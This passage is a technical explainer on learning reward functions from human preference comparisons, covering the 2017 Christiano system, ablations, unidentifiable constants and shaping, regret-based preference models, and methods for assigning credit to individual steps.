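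Training pushes the predicted reward of every step in a segment by the same amount, including steps that had nothing to do with the person's choice. The model can still learn about single steps because similar steps share a prediction. Suppose a segment of three good strides beats a segment of two good strides and a fall. The predicted reward for a good stride is pushed up three times and down twice, while the reward for a fall is pushed down once. Over hundreds of comparisons, the pushes on irrelevant steps mostly cancel, and those on the steps that decide people's choices add up. But the loss depends only on each segment's total predicted reward, so a model can also fit the labels by spreading reward almost evenly over each segment, which is a credit assignment problem.

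### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues' system, built at OpenAI and DeepMind, was the first to make this method work with deep neural networks on hard tasks. The agent, the labelling and the reward model's training ran in parallel, without waiting for one another. For robot tasks, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari games, it was a network that took the last four screen images as input.

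The researchers changed the basic fit by training an ensemble of three reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons. They rescaled each model's output separately before averaging, which prevents a model with large outputs from dominating. They also held back 1/e of the data, about 37 per cent, to check each model, and adjusted a penalty on large network weights until the loss on the held-back data was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

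They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. In the earlier example with a gap of 5, this cuts the slope after a reversed answer from 0.99 to 0.11. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the pair is, whereas the plain formula gives mistakes on obvious pairs a probability close to zero.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, later tested this allowance on 1,812 human comparisons. Fitting the share of random answers to the data left the average loss on unseen comparisons unchanged at 0.620. But they had already removed 93 of their 143 labellers for failing a comprehension test or making a glaring error, so there were probably few careless answers left for the allowance to account for.

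Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds for Atari. To choose queries, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the system then requested comparisons less often as training went on. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task.

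On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels from a perfect scripted teacher nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. But on a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly did better, apparently because people had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

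The seven Atari games were harder, and the human-trained agents used 5,500 comparisons each. Agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. With scripted labels, agents approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on scripted labels or slightly worse, and often matched agents given 40 per cent fewer scripted labels. The human-trained agent failed to clear the first level of Qbert, where short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

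In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Nobody had a reward function for this, and the robot learned it from 900 comparisons in under an hour. With 800 comparisons, a cheetah-like robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars.

These results show that the method can work with very little labelling, but they give less evidence of how reliably it works. Each human-labelled curve came from a single run, while the scripted curves averaged three or five. Members of the team labelled two of the robot tasks and all the new behaviours, and judged the new behaviours from videos.

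### What the ablations found

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using scripted labels. Choosing queries by disagreement between reward models helped in some tasks, but random queries did better in others. They also tried a single reward model in place of three. That version had to use random queries, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model, so comparing it with the full system doesn't isolate the value of averaging.

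Collecting all the labels at the start of training badly hurt performance. The agent reached states that the early clips didn't cover and learned to exploit the reward model's errors there. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

Replacing clips with single steps in the robot tasks also worsened the results, and matching the original results would have needed many more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, and beyond a certain point their judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time had started to grow this way.

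In the last ablation, the scripted teacher gave the true total reward of each segment, and the model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though a total contains more information. The reason is probably that the totals varied widely in size. In Atari, where the researchers clipped the rewards to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better. This may help explain why ratings did well for Metz and colleagues, who first sorted the totals into ten equal bands.

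### Later changes to the fit

Ensembles have remained common. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure with three models in one experiment. To save computing time, Metz and colleagues used a single network that makes four predictions, each from a different but overlapping part of the network, and averaged the results.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), each model predicts a spread as well as an average reward. The agent gets a bonus in states where the models' predictions differ, so that it gathers experience there. Before each round of training, the system tests every model on the newest comparisons and restarts the worst ones from scratch.

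Other researchers have changed the preference model itself. The ranked-list method in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best segment, then the best of the rest, and so on. To predict preferences, *Robometer* (2026) gives a large vision-language model both robot videos at once instead of scoring each separately, so the model can compare them in detail. With this change, a measure of how well its rewards follow progress through a task rose from 0.862 to 0.948, and a measure of how well it ranks attempts rose from 0.325 to 0.655. *Robometer* also trains on direct labels of progress and success. A model that only predicts the winner of a pair would give the agent no reward for individual steps.

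### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding a constant c to the predicted reward of every step raises the total for a segment of n steps by nc. If both segments in a pair have n steps, both totals rise by the same amount and neither the gap nor P changes, so c cannot be determined from such comparisons, however many are collected.

This does no harm if every episode has the same length, because every behaviour then gains the same amount. It matters a great deal when the agent can end an episode early. Suppose the walking robot has to reach a charging dock 20 steps away. It loses 1 point for each step and 30 for jumping into the hole beside it. Reaching the dock or jumping into the hole ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. The table gives undiscounted returns.

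| Behaviour | True reward | 2 added to every step | 1 taken from every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the dock (20 steps) | −20 | **+20** | −40 |
| Jump into the hole (1 step) | −30 | −28 | **−31** |
| Wander until time runs out (100 steps) | −100 | **+100** | −200 |
| Best choice | Dock | Wander | Hole |

All three reward functions fit a database of comparisons between equal-length segments equally well. One sends the robot to the dock, one makes it avoid the dock for as long as it can, and one makes it jump into the hole.

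Knox and colleagues had this problem with human labels. Their labellers compared three-step clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where reaching the destination or hitting a sheep ended the episode. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, the reward function fitted by assuming that labellers compare summed rewards produced a policy that scored −12.7. A model based on regret, which does not have this free constant, produced a policy that scored 0.999 on the same data.

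The same failure appears in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with all-positive learned rewards ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. All-negative rewards worked when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, they were shorter but the agents succeeded less often.

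### Scale and shaping

Comparisons also only partly determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises P from 0.73 to 0.88, so noisy answers carry information about scale. But doubling the rewards while halving β leaves every probability the same, and nobody knows a real person's β. If the answers never contradict one another, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, and only penalizing large weights or stopping training early will limit their growth.

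Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how strongly the agent reacts during training and how much the learned reward counts relative to anything added to it, such as a bonus for exploring. Christiano and colleagues therefore fixed the standard deviation of the rewards at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

Even perfectly consistent answers don't determine the reward function up to an overall multiplier. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who always prefers the better outcome will prefer winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, so their answers are the same. Occasional mistakes can help, because people make fewer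 of them when the gap in value is large, so the error rate reflects the size of the gap. In two sets of ten small tasks with gambles, error-free labels never led to a near-optimal policy, while noisy labels led to one for all ten tasks in one set and for none in the other.

A subtler freedom is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ(s) that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

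γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For example, if Φ is minus the distance to the dock and γ is 1, the robot gets an extra point for each metre of progress. The episode's total rises by the robot's starting distance from the dock, whatever route it takes there. A learned reward may include such a term without harm, and may even speed up training as a result.

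Adding a constant to the reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential Φ, except at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10 in every non-final state, shaping adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward for each step before the last. But Φ must be 0 in a final state, so shaping should add 0 + 10 = 10 to the step that ends the episode, which equals the sum of an endless series of discounted 1s. A plain constant adds only 1 to that step, so the agent loses out by finishing.

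*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what different kinds of data cannot determine about the reward. The results assume infinitely many comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise and a known β. If people compare only whole episodes, the data cannot determine shaping terms for which Φ is the same in every starting state. If they compare segments of every length, including an empty segment, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparing a segment with an empty one means judging whether the behaviour is better than nothing, which people never do when they compare clips of equal length.

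Their results show what the best possible data could achieve, but real databases fall far short of that ideal. With a few hundred labels, most pairs appear only once, so nobody can measure how often people would change their answer. Even ideal data don't constrain the reward for transitions that can't happen in the training environment. If a real robot can slip on wet grass and the simulated one can't, the learned reward for slipping depends on how the network extrapolates.

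### Practical remedies

Christiano and colleagues made all episodes equally long because an episode's end reveals information about the task. This also makes the constant harmless. When a robot fell over, the episode continued, and the environment's hidden reward included a penalty for falling that the agent had to learn about from the labels. A real robot, however, may be unable to carry on after a fall.

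Knox and colleagues instead fix the reward at 0 after an episode ends and ask people to compare clips that end at different times. A three-step clip might earn −1, −1 and then 50 for reaching the destination, a total of 48. A second clip starts one step later and includes one step after arrival, so it earns −1, 50 and 0, a total of 49. Adding 2 to every step up to and including arrival changes the totals to 54 and 53. This reverses the preference, so a person's answer gives some information about the constant. When they included such pairs in the fit to summed rewards, even a tenth of their data, about 180 comparisons, was enough for near-optimal driving every time.

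A computer can answer some of these questions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding 50 computer-labelled pairs to the human data led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset. But both remedies assume that time after the end is worth nothing. If finishing early frees a delivery robot for another job, people may reasonably value that time.

A designer who knows whether ending early is good can choose the sign of the reward accordingly. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) made all rewards negative in an aircraft-landing task because an early end usually meant success. In the dock example, negative rewards could still send the robot into the hole, so they are safe only when nearly every early ending is good.

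Many systems shift the rewards to an average of zero. This sets the constant from whatever behaviour the agent has stored, rather than from anything people said about the task. For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) penalises the square of the two scores' sum, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 move towards 0.5 and −0.5, with the same gap. This keeps the models in an ensemble from differing by arbitrary constants, which would look like real disagreement, but it would not settle whether a robot should finish its episode.

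Designers can check for a bad constant before relying on a reward model. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny tasks in which the agent can end the episode or keep going. Every step earns a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending or prolonging episodes will do well on one and badly on the other.

Another check is to add up the learned rewards around loops, meaning sequences of steps that return to the same state. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that doesn't discount can gain more by circling forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, used the best loop's total to predict whether treating the learned function as a reward would do better or worse than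 taking the action it scores highest in each state. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs in which the two methods performed differently. They also found that including steps after the end of an episode reduced the bias towards ending or prolonging it but did not remove it, so the check is still worth making when those steps are included.

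## What a person's label says about a segment

Summing rewards over a segment explains a person's label correctly only if the person judges the segment by what happens inside it. Suppose a robot walks equally well in two segments, but ends one beside its charging dock and the other on the far side of the field. Most people would prefer the first, even if the robot earned the same reward in both. A reward model trained to fit that preference using only rewards inside the segments will learn rewards the person never had in mind.

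### Four ways to score a segment

The plain sum of a segment's rewards is called the partial return. Researchers have proposed several scores to replace it in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the agent's decisions instead. Their score is minus the segment's regret, where

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

and V\* and Q\* are the state and action values under the best possible policy. Each term is the return the agent gave up by taking that action. An optimal segment has a regret of 0, and any other segment has a positive regret. If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in between cancel and leave

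regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, leave out the start and replace V\* with V, the labeller's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. They call this score the bootstrapped return:

partial return + V(end)

For example, a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its dock, so V\* is minus its distance from the dock in steps. The table compares three two-step segments, assuming that the labeller's estimate V is accurate.

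| Segment | Distance from dock | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | from 4 to 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| B | from 4 to 6 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| C | from 10 to 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

Under partial return, people are equally likely to prefer either segment in any pair. Under both regret and bootstrapped return, 98 per cent of people prefer A to B. If people judge by regret, 98 per cent prefer C to B, because the robot walked the right way in C. If they judge by bootstrapped return, 88 per cent prefer B to C, because the robot ended up closer to the dock in B.

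Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the best policy. To judge regret, a labeller needs to know how well an ideal robot would do from each position, which requires a good understanding of the whole environment. Their own model only asks the labeller to predict how the robot on the screen will carry on. For a segment of L steps, the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²r₍L−1₎ + γᴸ⁻¹ × [Q^π(s_L, a_L) + error]

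where π is the policy that produced the clip and the error is the labeller's mistake about its future. Suppose a clip ends two steps from the dock with a hole in between. An ideal robot would walk round the hole, so the position is a good one under the regret model. If the robot in the clip usually falls into holes, the position is bad under the SP3O model.

The objection is reasonable, but no evidence from human labels supports the alternative. Assmus and colleagues used simulated labels and calculated the future value from the rewards the robot later received. Their experiments test the SP3O algorithm, which trains a policy without a reward model, but don't test whether people label this way. People may also struggle to predict a robot's future from a two-second clip. With γ at 0.99, that prediction still has 61 per cent of its weight at the end of a 50-step segment.

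### What people did in the delivery study

Knox and colleagues compared the partial return and regret models using people's comparisons of clips of a delivery van. The van moves on a 10-by-10 grid and loses 1 point per move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. It gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Online workers learned these rules as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict different preferences.

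They then measured how well each model predicted comparisons it had not been trained on. The last column of the table converts the loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to a person's actual answer.

| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

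Regret predicts better than partial return, but no model predicts individual answers well. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights in the last row are 0.94 for the value of the end state and −0.53 for the value of the start state. Pure regret would give 1 and −1, and an accurate bootstrapped return would give 1 and 0. So people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way, and they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model predicts.

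The regret model also needed fewer labels. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but with between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. These results include the clips with early endings that Knox and colleagues added to help the partial return model, so they do not exaggerate that model's weakness.

The study partly answers the objection about unknown optimal policies. Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares, and regret still predicted the labels better. But the workers knew every price on the map, while someone watching a four-legged robot knows much less about what its joints could have done. The choice of pairs probably also made the gap between the models larger than it would be for random clips.

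### Which labels can reveal the right policy

Knox and colleagues ask how much labels would reveal about the reward function if people followed a preference model exactly. They imagine unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments of a fixed length. They call the model identifiable if every reward function that best fits these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

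Regret is provably identifiable. Optimal segments have a regret of 0, so they win more than half of their comparisons with any suboptimal segment. The labels therefore show which segments are optimal, and these contain all the optimal actions. The proof holds whether or not people make mistakes, as long as the segment with lower regret wins more often than not.

Partial return is not identifiable, for the reasons already given about gambles and added constants. Also, when segments last only one step, the discount factor has no effect on the sum, so we can't infer from the labels how much the person cares about later rewards.

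Regret labels solve the gambling problem, but they are rather demanding for the person giving them. In the earlier example, with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10, the person must prefer the gamble to the safe choice even in a clip where the gamble loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### When the labeller is wrong about the world

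A labeller's false beliefs can also distort the reward. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers clips in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that treats the labels as judgements of regret, and calculates regret from the real map, can fit these preferences only by putting a large reward on the left. If the algorithm instead fits the reward together with the labeller's value function V, V can account for the mistake without distorting the reward.

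Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated labellers on a 5-by-5 grid. Both had the same goal, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, far more than most projects can collect from people. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

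They also worked out what happens with unlimited labels when the designer assumes the wrong model. Fitting the bootstrapped return still works if people judge by partial return, since V can be 0 everywhere. It also works if people judge by regret and understand the environment correctly. Fitting partial return fails if people judge by bootstrapped return, and fitting regret fails if they judge by either of the other two. The bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption when labels are plentiful, but it has an extra function to learn, which is a drawback when labels are scarce.

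### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems fit partial return anyway, and many of them work. In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues proposed that these systems may be learning advantages instead of rewards. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). If people judge by regret, an algorithm that fits a number to each step and sums them will learn these advantages, and the designer will mistake them for rewards. In the dock example, the advantage is 0 for each step towards the dock and −2 for each step away.

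With exact advantages, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so whatever the discount factor, the agent gets the highest possible return only by always choosing a best action. Potential-based shaping also produces these advantages from the true reward when Φ is V\*, so the agent finds out immediately whether an action was good. Across 100 small grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward, although the fit used 100,000 error-free simulated comparisons per task.

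The mistake can do harm when the best action doesn't score 0 in every state, which can happen because the constant is free. If the fit adds 1.5 to every step's score, the robot gains 1 point each time it steps away from the dock and back, so it never docks.

A designer could subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. In 90 small grid tasks, this removed any difference between using the scores as rewards and taking the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if people judge by partial return. A designer who is confident that people judge by regret can skip the reward and have the agent take the highest-scoring action, since adding a constant to all the scores in a state doesn't change which action scores highest. Contrastive Preference Learning, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, also assumes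 that people judge by regret.

The same interpretation fits chatbot training. Designers usually score one response at a time and ignore later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but an advantage already reflects the later turns, so choosing the response with the highest advantage is correct.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with a much worse outcome. It has three states, which could describe a delivery robot. The robot waits for a parcel for 100 steps on average, then stands at the customer's door for a reward of −1, then hands over the parcel for a reward of 100. Always delivering earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the fitted reward for standing at the door is 5 instead of −1, because labellers like clips that end there. Under this reward, delivering earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the door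 earns 5. The robot therefore never hands over the parcel, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

They prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between reward and future value if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also prove that the standard fit can cause the confusion. If labellers judge by bootstrapped return and compare single moves from the same state, and the reward depends only on the state, then the fitted reward equals V plus a constant.

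The result doesn't contradict Knox and colleagues. An advantage measures how an action changes the robot's prospects, so waiting at the door scores below 0. A reward equal to V is high whenever the robot's prospects are good, and the robot can receive it at every step. The people in the delivery study adjusted for the start only half as much as regret requires, so a reward fitted to their labels may also partly reward good prospects. This risk is greatest in tasks where the agent can linger just before success and must wait a long time for another chance.

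### Getting people to label as the algorithm assumes

A designer can try to change how people label instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports several experiments on this with the delivery task. In one, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. Calculating these scores requires the true reward, so the experiment only shows that people can be influenced. In another, people learned to calculate one of the scores and practised with feedback. In a third, people received the same training and then judged clips of a spaceship in a different grid world.

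The easiest experiment to run changed only the question people were asked. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and to encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table compares each group with a control group. A better reward is one that led to near-optimal behaviour more often, judging from the researchers' plots.

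| Method | Target model | Shift in labels | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | Clear | Better |
| Score on screen | Regret | Clear | Better |
| Training, same task | Partial return | Clear | Worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | Clear | Better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | Clear | Better |
| Training, new task | Regret | None | Better |
| Reworded question | Partial return | Small | Better |
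| Reworded question | Regret | Not significant | Better |

The groups had about 40 people each in the first experiment but only nine or ten in the others, so the results for training and wording are tentative. The shift in labels also doesn't reliably predict the quality of the reward. Training people to use partial return on the same task changed their labels as intended but gave a worse reward. The researchers attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the right reward.

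The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out. There was also less room for improvement. On the new task, labels from untrained people fitted regret better than labels from people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the delivery task with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge the outcome, including where the van ended up. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret.

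### What to assume, and how to test it

A designer should assume that labels include a judgement about the future. If labellers know the task well, regret is the best-supported starting point, and asking about decision-making takes no extra effort. If they may be wrong about what the robot can do, it is safer to fit their estimate of the future separately, or to collect more pairs that end in the same state. A designer who keeps the standard fit should let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and check whether the agent can earn reward by lingering or going round in circles.

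A pilot batch can test these assumptions before the main labelling begins. The simplest test uses pairs like A and B in the dock example, which have equal partial returns but different endings. If 20 people each judge one such pair and 16 or more choose the segment that ends closer, partial return is a poor model of their judgements, because random choices would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time. Pairs like B and C then show whether people allow for the start.

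For a more precise answer, the designer can repeat Knox and colleagues' analysis on a small simulated task with a known reward. After teaching people the reward, the designer calculates V\* and fits a logistic regression to their answers, using the differences between the two segments in start value, partial return and end value as inputs. Weights in the ratio 0 : 1 : 0 suggest that people judge segments by partial return, −1 : 1 : 1 by regret, and 0 : 1 : 1 by bootstrapped return. A few hundred answers should be enough if the pairs vary widely on all three inputs, and the designer should set some aside to check the regression's predictions.

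This regression can't show whether people are thinking of the best policy or of the robot they are watching. One untested way to find out is to have one group watch the robot succeed and another watch it fail, then show both groups the same pairs. If their answers differ, the labels depend partly on what people expect from that robot, and old labels may become misleading as it improves. The pilot and the main study should word the question the same way, since different wording can change what the labels mean.

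## Working out which steps in a segment earned the label

A designer who knows what people are judging may still not know which steps decided a label, because each label covers dozens of them. Most algorithms need that information because they train the agent on a separate reward for every step.

### Different rewards that fit the same label

In segment A, the walking robot takes two steps, sidesteps a hole and takes two more steps. In segment B, it takes two steps, trips, gets up and takes one more step. A person prefers A. Each row of the table shows a reward function that gives A a total reward of 2 and B a total reward of 0.

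| Reward function | Step forward | Sidestep | Trip | Get up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Blame spread over two steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Blame on the wrong step | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| All credit to the sidestep | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four give an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers A, so they have the same loss and training does not favour the first. But they would lead the robot to behave very differently. Under the third, a fallen robot loses 2 points by getting up, so it learns to stay on the ground. Under the fourth, the robot sidesteps back and forth forever.

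The labels constrain only a segment's total reward, but the agent uses the reward for each step, so errors that cancel out within a segment no longer cancel. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a distribution shift, because the reward model trains on whole segments and then scores single steps. It describes the same mismatch in language models, where people compare whole responses but the standard algorithm rewards individual tokens (words or parts of words).

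In principle, more labels can remove the ambiguity if comparisons are unlimited, as Skalse and colleagues assume, or if rewards are linear, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. Neither condition is close to holding for a neural network trained on 200 comparisons of 50-step segments.

Torne and colleagues saw such errors on a real robot setting a table. A reward model trained on overall comparisons produced a large spike in reward near the end of an episode, when the robot wasn't completing any part of the task. Their model with named axes rewarded the robot when it put down the plates, cup and cutlery. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on comparisons of whole episodes, and the researchers suspect poor credit assignment caused the noise in their results, though they didn't test this.

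Learned rewards can also be too similar across steps. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task in which a robot arm unplugs a peg. More than 40 per cent of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but a plain reward model gave most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. They argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher total. In fact it continues to separate them, but its effect weakens quickly as the gap grows. If the totals of two 50-step segments differ by 5, an average of only 0.1 per step, the model already predicts with more than 99 per cent probability that the preferred one will be chosen.

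If the reward model overrates a single step, an offline agent can choose a worse route to reach it. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two recorded routes from the agent's starting point, one of which is the best possible. A third recorded route, from a different start, crosses the worse one and ends with a step worth 2, which the reward model scores as 3. The agent joins the beginning of the worse route to this overrated step. The combined route has the highest predicted return, but nobody judged it as a whole, and it is worse than the best recorded route.

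### Weighting steps by attention

*Preference Transformer* replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. For each step it calculates two vectors, a query q and a key k, and sets

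wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ softmaxₜ(qᵢ · kₜ)

where H is the number of steps. For each i, the softmax turns the H products into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the weights also add up to 1.

The researchers labelled the comparisons themselves. On four maze datasets, agents trained on the new model's rewards scored 49 on average, against 20 with a plain reward model and 59 with the true reward. On four locomotion datasets, they averaged 84, the same as with the true reward, against 62 with the plain model. The weights rose sharply at plausible moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

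However, these results don't show that the weights caused the improvement, because the new model also takes the history of the segment into account. History matters for tasks like a double backflip, where the reward for the second rotation has to depend on whether there was a first. A one-legged robot learned the double backflip from the new model with 300 comparisons, but couldn't learn it from a plain reward model.

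The plain model was also a weak baseline. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) retuned it on the same human labels for eight of the datasets, and also trained it on shorter pieces of the segments. Its average score rose from 68 to 84, above Preference Transformer's 79. This comparison left out the maze tasks, where Preference Transformer's lead had been largest. In Gao and colleagues' tests on eight Meta-World tasks, Preference Transformer's average success rate was 34 per cent with 100 labels, against 45 per cent for the plain model, and 39 per cent against 42 with 200 labels.

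Attention will probably bring only modest gains, for two reasons. First, the weights are learned from the same labels as the rewards, so they add no information about individual steps. Second, the agent receives r̂ₜ without its weight. A step with a weight of 0.02 and a reward of 5 adds only 0.1 to the total that the labels constrain, but the agent gets the full 5. The labels therefore put the least constraint on the rewards of the steps with the lowest weights.

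### Redistributing reward by importance

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from a different source. They train a world model, a transformer that predicts the next state from the steps so far. The steps that get the most attention in this prediction count as important, on the theory that people also judge behaviour by the moments that best summarise it. If αₜ is the importance of step t and Ĝ is the segment's total predicted reward, each step gets the target

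αₜ × Ĝ

The reward model then minimises the usual preference loss plus a penalty on the squared difference between its rewards and these targets. For segment A, with a total of 2 and importances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the targets are 0.2, 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. Segment B's total is 0, so all its targets are 0, however important the trip was. Since importances are never negative, every target in a segment has the same sign as the total. The penalty therefore can't identify a mistake in a good segment, so finding one depends on the preference loss.

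Verma and Metcalf tested the method online, with the world model learning from the agent's own experience. The table gives the average results as a percentage of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved.

| Method | Six Meta-World tasks | Three locomotion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 56 | 48 |
| SURF | 56 | 55 |
| Hindsight PRIOR | 66 | 59 |

Giving every step the same importance did about as well as PEBBLE, so the importance estimates seem to help. In a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with a fifth of the labels wrong beat PEBBLE with all labels correct. Part of the gain comes from knowledge of how the environment works, because another way of building that knowledge into the reward model also improved on PEBBLE, though by less.

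The theory about human attention remains untested, because the labels came from a scripted teacher that added up all rewards equally and gave no step extra weight for being a good summary. The method must have helped in some other way, perhaps because the steps that shape the future in these tasks also tend to earn reward. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may care about states other than those the world model picks out.

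### Comparing each step with a demonstration

Gao and colleagues' method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), gets its information about single steps from an expert demonstration. For each step of a labelled segment, it finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ between them. Nearest-neighbour search can also spread labels to unlabelled states, but here it only sets the weights:

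wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

The sum in the denominator covers all steps of the segment. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. When τ is close to 0, nearly all the weight goes to the step most like the expert's, and when τ is very large, all steps count equally. The weighted return, Σ wₜ r̂ₜ, replaces the unweighted sum in the Bradley-Terry formula.

For example, say that three steps lie at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 from the demonstration, and τ is 0.7.

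| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| exp(−d/0.7) | 0.751 | 0.240 | 0.057 |
| Weight | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Change in reward if the segment wins | +0.036 | +0.011 | +0.003 |

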